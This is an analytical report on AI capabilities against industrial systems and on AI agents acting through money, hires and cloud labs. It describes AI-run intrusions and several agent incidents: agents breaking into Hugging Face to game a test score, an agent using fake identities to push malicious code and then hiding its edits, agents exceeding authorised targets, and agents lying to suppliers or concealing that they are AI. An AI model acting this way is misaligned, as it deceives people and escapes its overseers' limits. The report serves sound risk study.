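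Many attackers who could do damage also choose not to. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that organised criminals mostly want money, and that hurting people is bad for business. He thinks states hold back for fear of retaliation. If he is right, destructive attacks are rare partly because attackers have held back, so their small number is a poor measure of what attackers could do. Dragos's researchers report that several groups have moved from looking around industrial networks to learning how to disrupt industrial processes, which suggests that their governments want them ready to act.

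States may have held back in their attacks, which makes it harder to predict what an AI acting on its own would do. A government has its own cities and power stations, which an enemy could attack in return. An AI might have only rented servers, so the threat of retaliation would deter it less, but it would also have a strong reason to avoid discovery. By the end of every attack in the table, the staff knew something was wrong, and an AI that depended on those people for electricity would have to consider what they might do next.

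## How well can current AI systems attack industrial systems?

In simulations and laboratories, leading AI models can now break into industrial networks and take control of equipment, though mostly when nobody is trying to stop them. In real attacks, people have used AI to pick out industrial systems and write attack scripts. There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI disrupting a physical process on its own.

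### A simulated industrial site

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for a person or an AI to attack. One, The Last Ones, resembles a company's office network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

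In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but that it could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing parts of that range, so we can learn little from the failure about how well it could handle industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed before it reached the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

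A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. The model therefore got through both the office and industrial steps in at least three attempts. The post doesn't specify where the other seven Cooling Tower attempts failed. A conclusion about what AI can't do to a control system thus went out of date in about a month.

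Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run plant. The model starts with network access, so it doesn't have to break in from outside. The ranges have no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The missing alarms matter a great deal for a model that fails more often than it succeeds. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times will probably succeed at least once:

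1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent

Now suppose that each failed attempt has an even chance of alerting the staff, who then lock the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is:

0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46 percent

The chance of raising the alarm is invented, and the success rate is uncertain. Three successes in ten attempts could easily come from a model whose true rate is 10 percent or 60 percent. But the example shows why a range without defenders can make a persistent, unreliable attacker look more dangerous than it would be in a closely monitored plant. Few plants are closely monitored, however, so many real sites may resemble the range.

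AISI's results could also understate what the model can do. AISI let it read and write up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) in each attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit, so someone willing to spend more might get better results. But AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may not always mean that a model used the skills the test was meant to measure.

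AISI has since tested newer models, including the Chinese model Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it didn't announce another Cooling Tower result in the posts it listed up to late October 2026. It says it is developing ranges with active defences. Results on those would be more informative than a higher score on Cooling Tower.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may soon catch up. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best of them were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to Cooling Tower, an open-weight model would be able to complete it between September and December 2026. AISI warns that open-weight models may take longer to match the recent jump by Mythos Preview. Once they do, users will be able to remove the models' safeguards, and developers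 won't be able to recall downloaded copies.

### Real controllers

Two security companies have tried AI on real industrial devices. One of them, Forescout, tested whether AI could adapt an attack on one programmable logic controller (PLC) to work on another. Its researchers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to the second PLC. According to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, they crashed the PLC and then ran their own code on it.

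Claude needed a lot of help. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that a researcher worked with it at each step, and that in one session it misread part of the controller's software and produced an attack that didn't work. The final stage cost more than $500 in model usage fees. When the researchers tried to go further, they ruined the controller.

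Forescout thinks criminals will mostly prefer easier methods for now. In *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, Jones (2026) presents the test as showing that Claude could help hackers develop attacks on the kind of controllers water utilities use. Both conclusions can be true, because Claude was helping people who already knew a good deal about controllers. The difficult part was getting code to run on the device. Once the team could do that, Forescout found, AI wrote several working follow-up programs within minutes.

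The $500 fee is a weak barrier. As TechRadar points out, a government would hardly notice it, and an AI that could earn money might not either. The need for an expert's help is a much stronger barrier, at least for an AI acting alone. An AI would also need a controller to practise on, and perhaps a spare in case it ruined the first. Ruining the controller in a real attack would be a failure for an attacker who wanted to keep using it, but might be enough for one who wanted to stop a pump.

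Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, ran a broader test in its laboratory in Virginia. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes the test site, a mock factory with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Booz Allen told the AI models which parts of the network they could explore but gave them no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight goals. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

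One run took just over 16 minutes from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone. The models also recovered from mistakes. One tried to change what the operators saw, found that the screens hadn't changed, worked out that it had edited the wrong version and took over the display on its next attempt. The same model found a gateway with open connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. It recognised that it could command the controllers while making "the operator screens lie", as Stuxnet did at Natanz.

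Unlike AISI's ranges, this network had some defences. Firewalls and security software slowed the models or flagged their activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a setting on the equipment blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. The models often got around these defences, mostly by using default passwords and the devices' normal commands. Better passwords would therefore have made the test harder, though the attacks in Poland showed that real plants also leave default passwords in place.

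"All eight goals" means that the models reached each goal at least once. Help Net Security doesn't report how many runs failed or mention any staff trying to stop the models. The models also had to wait for human approval before causing any physical effect, so a person could have prevented a dangerous mistake. Booz Allen (2026) has a commercial interest in the result, because in September it launched a product to defend against autonomous AI attackers, alongside another report on how dangerous they had become.

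### Plans that someone called viable

In October 2026, the security company Frenos published a much larger study of AI models' ability to plan attacks on industrial systems, with 16,980 tests on ten models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, 13,884 tests asked for a single decision, 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan, and 576 were simulated runs. The headline figure of about 90 percent is a share of the 2,520 complete-plan tests, not of all 16,980.

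According to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), Frenos gave AI models information about possible targets, so they didn't have to find one, and asked them to put together the steps needed to reach a particular objective. Their scores varied greatly.

| Models (Frenos did not name them) | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three commercial models | 89.5 to 92.9 percent |
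| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9 to 31.9 percent |
| Best open-weight model from outside the United States | 36.2 percent |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2 percent |

Neither Sabin nor Yeni Şafak says who judged whether the plans were viable or what standard a plan had to meet, so the percentages are best treated as Frenos's own assessment. Engineers who knew the plants might have been stricter. Frenos itself said that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed that they had access they didn't have.

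CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog* shows that Frenos also sells a service that simulates attacks on industrial networks. The company therefore benefits when plant owners worry about AI. That doesn't make the results wrong, and Frenos acknowledged that the study did not show AI finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. But it withheld the models' names, so other researchers can't check the scores by testing the same models.

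The low scores are also hard to interpret. A model may have failed because it didn't know enough, or because its makers had trained it to refuse. Yeni Şafak attributes the gap between commercial and open-weight models to differences in safeguards, but stronger safeguards would normally lower a model's score, and the commercial models did best. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the models had only a fairly simple setup and might have done better with more sophisticated tools.

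If the scores are roughly right, a few models are good at putting the steps of an attack in order when someone gives them the facts. The tests by AISI and Booz Allen address whether they could discover those facts, or cope when one of them turned out to be false. A planner that never interacts with the plant can't detect, for example, that a valve in its plan is stuck.

### Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data, with help from commercial AI models. One victim was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area, which was attacked in January, according to SecurityWeek. The security company Gambit uncovered the campaign and brought in Dragos to assess the danger to the utility's control systems.

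Dragos examined 350 files and other traces of the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. It concluded that Claude had been the "primary technical executor", planning the intrusion and writing and deploying the tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. OpenAI's models played a smaller part, analysing data and producing text in Spanish. OpenAI acknowledged that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the hacked systems, and said it had banned the accounts.

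The attacker seems to have had no experience of industrial systems and was looking for data to steal. While exploring the office network, Claude came across a gateway to the utility's industrial equipment. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude recognised on its own that the gateway was a potentially critical target. The attacker then told Claude to attack it. Claude studied the supplier's documentation and tried likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything beyond the gateway.

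The most worrying feature of the case is that Claude helped choose the target. Without Claude, the attacker might have copied the data and left, never noticing that the network led to a water system. But a person still decided to attack, and reasonably good passwords were enough to stop the attack. The same approach might have worked at the smaller Polish heat and power plant.

### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

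On 19 August 2026, five American agencies, including CISA and the FBI, warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that target Siemens controllers exposed to the internet. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling this an active threat and "not a theoretical risk". The scripts imitate legitimate monitoring software and can read or change a controller's memory and program. The affected products include some safety controllers.

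The agencies described the "active threat" as reconnaissance and the development of capabilities, not damage already done. They believed attackers were reading information from controllers to prepare for later attacks that would change something. They did not attribute the activity to any group or country.

The agencies' advisory said that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write a working script. That is plausible, but the attackers also used freely available software to communicate with Siemens controllers and looked for ones with default or weak passwords. A competent programmer could have combined the same pieces without AI. The advisory is good evidence that attackers find AI useful, but weaker evidence that it lets them do things they couldn't do before.

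### Does AI supply the missing knowledge?

Help Net Security argues that AI began to supply attackers with process knowledge in Monterrey, because a model that can identify an industrial gateway and explain why it matters does what attackers couldn't do themselves. By contrast, the article says, the developers of ZionSiphon, an unfinished program aimed at Israeli water plants, lacked this ability.

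The ZionSiphon and Monterrey cases are not quite comparable. ZionSiphon's developers had already chosen their targets and the damage they wanted to do. In Monterrey, Claude found the gateway to the industrial network but never had to decide what to do beyond it. Knowing that a gateway leads to pumps is useful, but it is far from knowing which pump to stop, for how long, and what would fail as a result.

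Dragos's own conclusion was more cautious. WaterWorld reports that the AI models invented no new techniques for attacking industrial systems and mainly sped up the use of publicly available ones. Booz Allen's laboratory results are consistent with this. The models did what a skilled engineer could have done, but a single run covered work that used to take several specialists working for days.

Still, speed and knowledge are hard to separate. An attacker who has never seen a PLC could learn about them from manuals in a few months. If a model can give her the relevant parts in an afternoon, it saves her time but also supplies knowledge she would probably never have bothered to acquire. In Booz Allen's test, one model identified a protective relay, a device that cuts the power when it detects an electrical fault, and recognised that it was important for safety. The model had no documents about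 the plant, so it must have relied on general knowledge of such equipment.

General knowledge of this kind is in textbooks, so it isn't surprising that language models have it. But much of the knowledge about a particular plant may be scattered among its staff, as Lee's argument suggests. A model would have to find it in the plant's records, deduce it from the plant's data or discover it by experiment. None of the published tests described here measured whether an AI could work out how to break equipment at an unfamiliar plant while its safety systems were working. Moving a robotic arm shows that an AI can control the arm, but not that it could work out how to break equipment, because the arm is designed to move.

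CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older analysis from a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that attackers could use machine learning to model an industrial process and so fail less often at this harder problem. CSET thought this would help good attackers but not less sophisticated ones. In Monterrey, a different tool, a general-purpose chatbot available to almost anyone, helped an attacker with no industrial experience get as far as the gateway. Beginners may therefore get further into a network than they used to, but the best attackers are still the most likely to break something complicated.

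On present evidence, AI provides general industrial knowledge and speeds up familiar steps, but nobody has shown publicly that it can supply the detailed understanding that an attack like Stuxnet requires. AI could still help one person attempt many more attacks like those on the French supermarkets and the Minnesota water works, which needed little of that understanding.

Trial and error might also help an AI attack industrial systems. Thomas told Sabin that AI doesn't have a problem with patience, and another security specialist, Paul Shaver, said that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts. Sabin adds that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected messages that even a failed attack may disrupt them. This sensitivity is an obstacle for an attacker who wants to control a process precisely, but it lowers the skill needed to stop one.

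### Attacks that nobody asked for

In all these tests and attacks, a person wanted the AI to break into something. An AI acting on its own would have to choose to do so, and there is now some evidence that agents can. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

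People had given the agents a hacking test, and the agents broke into an outside company to do well on it, which nobody responsible had wanted. They didn't need to want power to do this. The episode shows that agents can reach real computers outside a test without permission, and that large numbers of them can work together while doing it. It doesn't show that agents could operate an industrial plant or would try to, because Hugging Face's servers are not industrial equipment.

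OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra's perfect score evidently doesn't carry over to every situation, because in September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra made unauthorised attacks through other people's software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI also says that AISI, in its own July test, identified 19 cases of models exceeding their limits, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

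An AI agent might cause physical harm without looking for an industrial plant. While searching a company's network for data, it could find an industrial controller and send it messages to identify it. At a site with old or delicate equipment, those messages alone might interrupt operations. The chance in any one case is probably small, but companies are giving agents access to more and more networks, and an agent that wasn't trying to disrupt equipment would have no particular reason to avoid the risk.

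No AI acting on its own is publicly known to have disrupted a physical process. In October 2026, Help Net Security wrote that nobody had publicly attributed the attacks on American water systems, or the four-day shutdown of a British gas-turbine plant, to AI. In the case of the Israeli food plant, Moyal suspects only that AI helped human attackers. Investigators could miss an AI's involvement, since a controller's records may show which command arrived but not who or what wrote it. They would be more likely to find evidence of AI in the attacker's tools and messages, which is how Dragos recognised Claude's work in Monterrey.

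## What could an AI get done through people, purchases and laboratories?

An AI that couldn't get into a factory's network could still place an order with the factory or pay someone to do a job. To order a few dozen metal brackets, it would need money, a name to put on the order, a drawing the factory could follow, and a way to check that the right brackets had arrived. AI agents have done parts of this in real businesses and laboratories, but people supplied the starting money and the legal identity, and often had to catch the agents' mistakes.

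### Money

Karnofsky's argument relies on AIs being able to earn money, and the best-documented attempts so far have involved running small shops. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, put a version of Claude in charge of a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into selling things below cost. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in to help.

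Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports better results in a second phase, after the company switched to newer models, gave the agent software for tracking customers and stock, and made it look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. The company also added a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline, but that AI approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

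People still stacked the shelves, and the agent had to check with a human before buying anything. The agent and its AI boss were also ready to sign an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 US law, until an employee told them about the law.

Andon Labs has since opened a shop on a San Francisco street. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired two people. After five months $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. At that rate the remaining money would last less than eight months, though some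 of a new shop's costs are one-time.

Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, and the café has had similar trouble. UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* reports early sales of just over $5,700 against a starting budget of more than $21,000, much of which was spent on setting up.

These results are weak evidence that an AI couldn't support itself. It's hard for anyone to get rich selling candles and board games, and Andon Labs says it never expected the San Francisco shop to make a profit. An AI might do better at paid programming, or it might steal. But an AI acting alone would have no founders to give it $100,000 or absorb its losses.

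Many purchases don't take much money, however. The brackets might cost less than a day's rent on Luna's shop, which is about $250.

### A name to act under

Landlords, wholesalers and job sites want to know who they are dealing with, so Luna used its owners' identity. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* reports that within five minutes of starting, Luna had profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and had uploaded Andon Labs' articles of incorporation to prove the business was real. The founders helped with the lease and permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), and Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer.

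Mona did more of the paperwork itself. PBS reports that it arranged electricity and internet contracts, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. But the café belonged to a real company, so officials and suppliers had someone to hold responsible.

Workers may ask fewer questions than landlords. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some applicants a job after one phone call of 5 to 15 minutes, and didn't always tell them it was an AI unless they asked. Luna said that mentioning this in a job listing would "likely deter good applicants". A person hired this way could work for an AI without knowing it, even if nobody had forged a document.

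An AI with no company behind it could invent people instead, as one agent did during an AISI test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran seven models on its cyber ranges a total of 122 times, with access to the real internet and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. Ten of the runs produced 19 cases of models exceeding their limits, in which the agents targeted real people and organisations.

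In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, who refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent files directly to people so that they or their AI coding tools would run them. One member of the public suspected a trick and opened the code only in an isolated environment.

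Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to solve the exercise, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led it to believe that there was no permitted solution. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, since agents also did this in some runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent understood that the people were real. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says the margin between success and failure was sometimes narrow and depended on people being careful.

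Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21 percent) included unauthorised actions. That may overstate how often an agent would start taking such actions by itself, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The reuse is also worrying, since an AI that has built up a false identity can evidently pass it on to other agents. The actions went on from 25 to 28 July before AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within an hour.

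The incident shows that current models will try this kind of deception without anyone suggesting it. But accounts on a code-sharing site are easy to open, so we can't conclude that an agent could also invent a person who would pass a bank's identity checks.

### Getting people to agree

The maintainer could read the code and see that it was bad, but someone an AI asks for a donation or a favour often has less evidence to judge by. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, each of these people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.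 A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each, a week's notice | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |

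The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, so a lead of 4.6 points is large. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could be chance.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants were bad at telling when their partner was making things up.

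In the fourth experiment, people had a conversation and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These experiments weaken the general idea that humans are already about as persuasive as anything could be, at least in writing. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests, because giving a few pence to a children's charity hardly counts as acting against one's interests. They also provide less evidence about Lee's point that trust and personal contact matter, since everyone in them was talking to a stranger by text.

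The AI's effect on participants' opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Someone moving a parcel for an AI would need to stay persuaded only until it arrived, but to keep loyal followers the AI would have to keep talking to them. It would first have to reach them through platforms that may demand proof of identity.

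An AI may not need to be persuasive to get ordinary work done. Luna's staff answered a job advertisement, and a workshop makes brackets for anyone who pays.

### Skilled work by instruction

The guests at the storytelling event that language models planned only had to turn up, but laboratory work takes skill that a willing helper may lack. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI could make up for a lack of skill. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that model the work of making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with some of their safety filters off.

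The participants had no teacher or written procedure and had to work out for themselves which materials to ask for. Of the 77 with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is almost no evidence about which group was better, but few beginners succeeded even with AI.

AI did seem to help people get started. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely with AI) to 2.62. People with AI requested their first materials sooner but asked for the right ones about as often as the other group, partly because the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how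 to hold and move things, which is hard to explain in text.

The trial took place from June to August 2025, so its models are more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. An AI could also hire a trained technician instead of a beginner. She would need far less instruction, but she would be more likely to realise what the work was for, and to refuse or report it. The AI could give her only a harmless-looking part of the job, but then it would have to fit the parts together through people who didn't know the plan.

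### Checking the work

An employer who is never in the building has to rely on cameras, photographs and what the staff say. Luna was bad at this. The Next Web reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company then reviewed the decision and dismissed the employee. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up.

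The agents also made decisions that made no sense on site. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the extras up for sale. When it tried to hire a painter online, it chose Afghanistan from the list of locations. Willison (2026) reports that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

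Staff caught many of these mistakes because they knew what the business was for. Felix, one of Luna's clerks, said it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor empty. A secret project would lose much of this help, because workers who didn't know its purpose couldn't correct a mistaken order, and those who did might go to the police.

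People can also cheat an employer that can't see them. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked the vending agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot. A workshop could take a deposit from an AI and send the wrong brackets, or none, and an AI that was breaking the law would struggle to recover the money in court.

Accounts differ on how much Luna does alone. *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes most of its decisions without human input, such as ordering tinned seafood and changing shifts. The Next Web's article says that every important decision so far followed a prompt from a person. Both may be right, since decisions like ordering tinned seafood are minor, but an AI's own account of its independence is the weaker evidence.

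The agents have become more useful in other ways. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, held the interviews and made the offer. Hiring people may therefore already be easier for an AI than supervising them.

### Laboratories that take orders

An automated laboratory avoids many of these problems, because its robots follow instructions exactly and send the results back as data. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to what OpenAI calls a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers run remotely through software. GPT-5 designed experiments, the robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

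The project aimed to make a common laboratory method of producing proteins cheaper. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the companies' paper on the project, reports that the system cut the cost per gram of protein by 40 percent compared with the best earlier result.

This is much stronger evidence than the shops provide that an AI can direct physical work, but it covers one well-understood process whose result machines could measure. R&D World describes the work as needing "minimal human intervention" over six months, although the companies had chosen the problem, built the connection and agreed to pay for the experiments. Both also had something to sell, and Ginkgo acknowledged in its press release on ManufacturingTomorrow that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and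 Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* judged the results measurable but the limitations significant.

The timing fits Kelly and Lee's point that some knowledge takes time to acquire. An average round contained about 6,000 mixtures, far more than a person could easily test by hand, but the six rounds took six months, or one a month.

An AI could get similar help from ordinary contract manufacturers. A machine shop already has the skill that the novices in the laboratory trial lacked, and it can check the parts it makes against the drawing. The AI would need to know what to ask for, but not how to make it. The drawback is that the supplier would see the design.

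### Checks on customers

A supplier can ask who a customer is and what the order is for. Checking the customer's identity would stop an agent that had only an invented name. It wouldn't stop an agent that misused its own company's account, since the company would be real, or a person who had agreed to place the order in her own name, as the human allies in Karnofsky's scenario do.

Asking what an order is for works only if the supplier can recognise a bad answer. A supplier can't tell from a bracket what it will hold up, and couldn't do business if it had to treat every bracket as suspicious. Close checks make more sense for the few goods and laboratory services that could do great harm. Even then, a supplier that sees only one order may miss a plan spread across several suppliers, unless those suppliers compare records.

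Suppliers also can't rely on what an agent tells them. PBS reports that in an earlier simulation of a vending business, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal and promised customers refunds that it never paid.

The owner of an agent can also check its purchases. Anthropic did this by keeping its shopkeeper agent away from the payment system, so that a person saw each purchase before it went through. This check is simple and effective as long as the owner keeps it in place, but approving every order soon becomes tedious, and people are now building businesses without it. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that gives agents email, a telephone, a web browser and banking so that they can run a company. It is still a research preview with a waiting list. If services like it become common, suppliers will have no reason to find an order from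 an AI strange.

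## Could attacks on infrastructure add up to a catastrophe?

Attacks on industrial systems have so far spoiled food, wrecked some machines and cut off heat or electricity for up to two days. To cause a national catastrophe, an attack would have to disable far more sites and keep them out of action for weeks. A capable attacker could perhaps do that to one country. It's much harder to see how attacks on infrastructure could kill everyone. An AI seeking power might also gain more from controlling the machinery than from breaking it.

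RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) examines six threats that could seriously harm or set back civilisation: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It does not list attacks on infrastructure separately. Most of the six threats would kill people directly or ruin harvests, whereas a power cut kills few people at first but becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts.

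### How could a local failure spread?

The simplest way to turn a local problem into a national one is to attack many sites at once, because repairs then take longer even if no site suffers worse damage. Suppose a country has 20 repair crews working around the clock, and each crew needs six hours to get a pumping station running again. After an attack on 20 stations, all of them work again within six hours. After an attack on 2,000, the last ones have to wait much longer:

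2,000 ÷ 20 × 6 hours = 600 hours, or 25 days

These numbers are invented. Crews would start with the most important stations, and neighbouring countries could send help unless they were under attack too.

Shared equipment makes a very large failure more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of stopping each of 100 power stations. If the stations have nothing in common, about ten will stop, and the chance of losing even half of them is practically zero. Now suppose they all use the same controller, and the attack relies on a single flaw in it that has a 10 percent chance of still being there. The average loss is still ten stations, but the chance of losing all 100 is 10 percent. A shared supplier, contractor or mobile network can have the same effect.

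Electricity matters more than any other service because almost all the others need it. Waterworks and filling stations use electric pumps, and the batteries in mobile phone masts usually last only hours. The grid also needs some of these services, since engineers have to talk to one another to restart it and gas-fired power stations need gas. A backup generator protects a hospital only until the fuel runs out, and the depot that supplies the fuel may need electricity to pump it.

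Large equipment is also slow to replace. An engineer with a backup copy can reload a controller's program in minutes, but manufacturers build big transformers and turbines to order, which can take a year or more. Cuba gives some idea of life without enough fuel and spare parts. Its whole grid was down or failing from 18 to 22 October 2024, and more nationwide blackouts followed. Cubans suffered a great deal, but the state did not collapse.

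### What limits the damage?

Different plants use different equipment, so an attack written for one controller may do nothing to another. AI could weaken this protection, because many copies of an AI could each adapt the attack to a different plant. Each copy would still need to understand its plant, at least to break machinery rather than just stop it.

Repair crews and manual operation limit how long a service stays down. Defenders can also react after the first attack, as when Minnesota warned its other towns and many Belgian shops moved their freezers to a safer connection. An attacker who targets a country's plants one at a time will therefore find the later ones better protected.

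The obvious answer is to strike everywhere at once, but then the attacker has to prepare everywhere without anyone noticing. If an intruder hides in 50 plants, and each has a 2 percent chance of discovering her before the attack, the chance that none of them does is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36 percent

An attack on many plants could still go ahead after one plant discovers the attacker's program. But if a human team used the same program at every plant to save a lot of work, staff at the first plant to find it could tell the others what to look for. An AI could write a different program for each plant with little extra work, so it might keep more of its access after a discovery than a human team would.

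### The Lloyd's scenario

In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published *Business Blackout*, a detailed scenario of an attack on the American power grid. According to Greentech Media, the attackers in the scenario spend years planting a program called Erebos in the control systems of power stations in the north-eastern United States. The program looks for plants without protection against a type of attack the industry had known about for nearly a decade. It then overloads and burns out up to 50 generators in a single day.

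In a scenario from Lloyd's (2015), 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power. More people die as health and safety systems fail. Water supplies suffer because electric pumps stop, and ports shut down. Some power returns within 24 hours, but the rest takes weeks. The cost to the American economy ranges from $243 billion to about $1 trillion, or roughly 1 to 6 percent of annual GDP.

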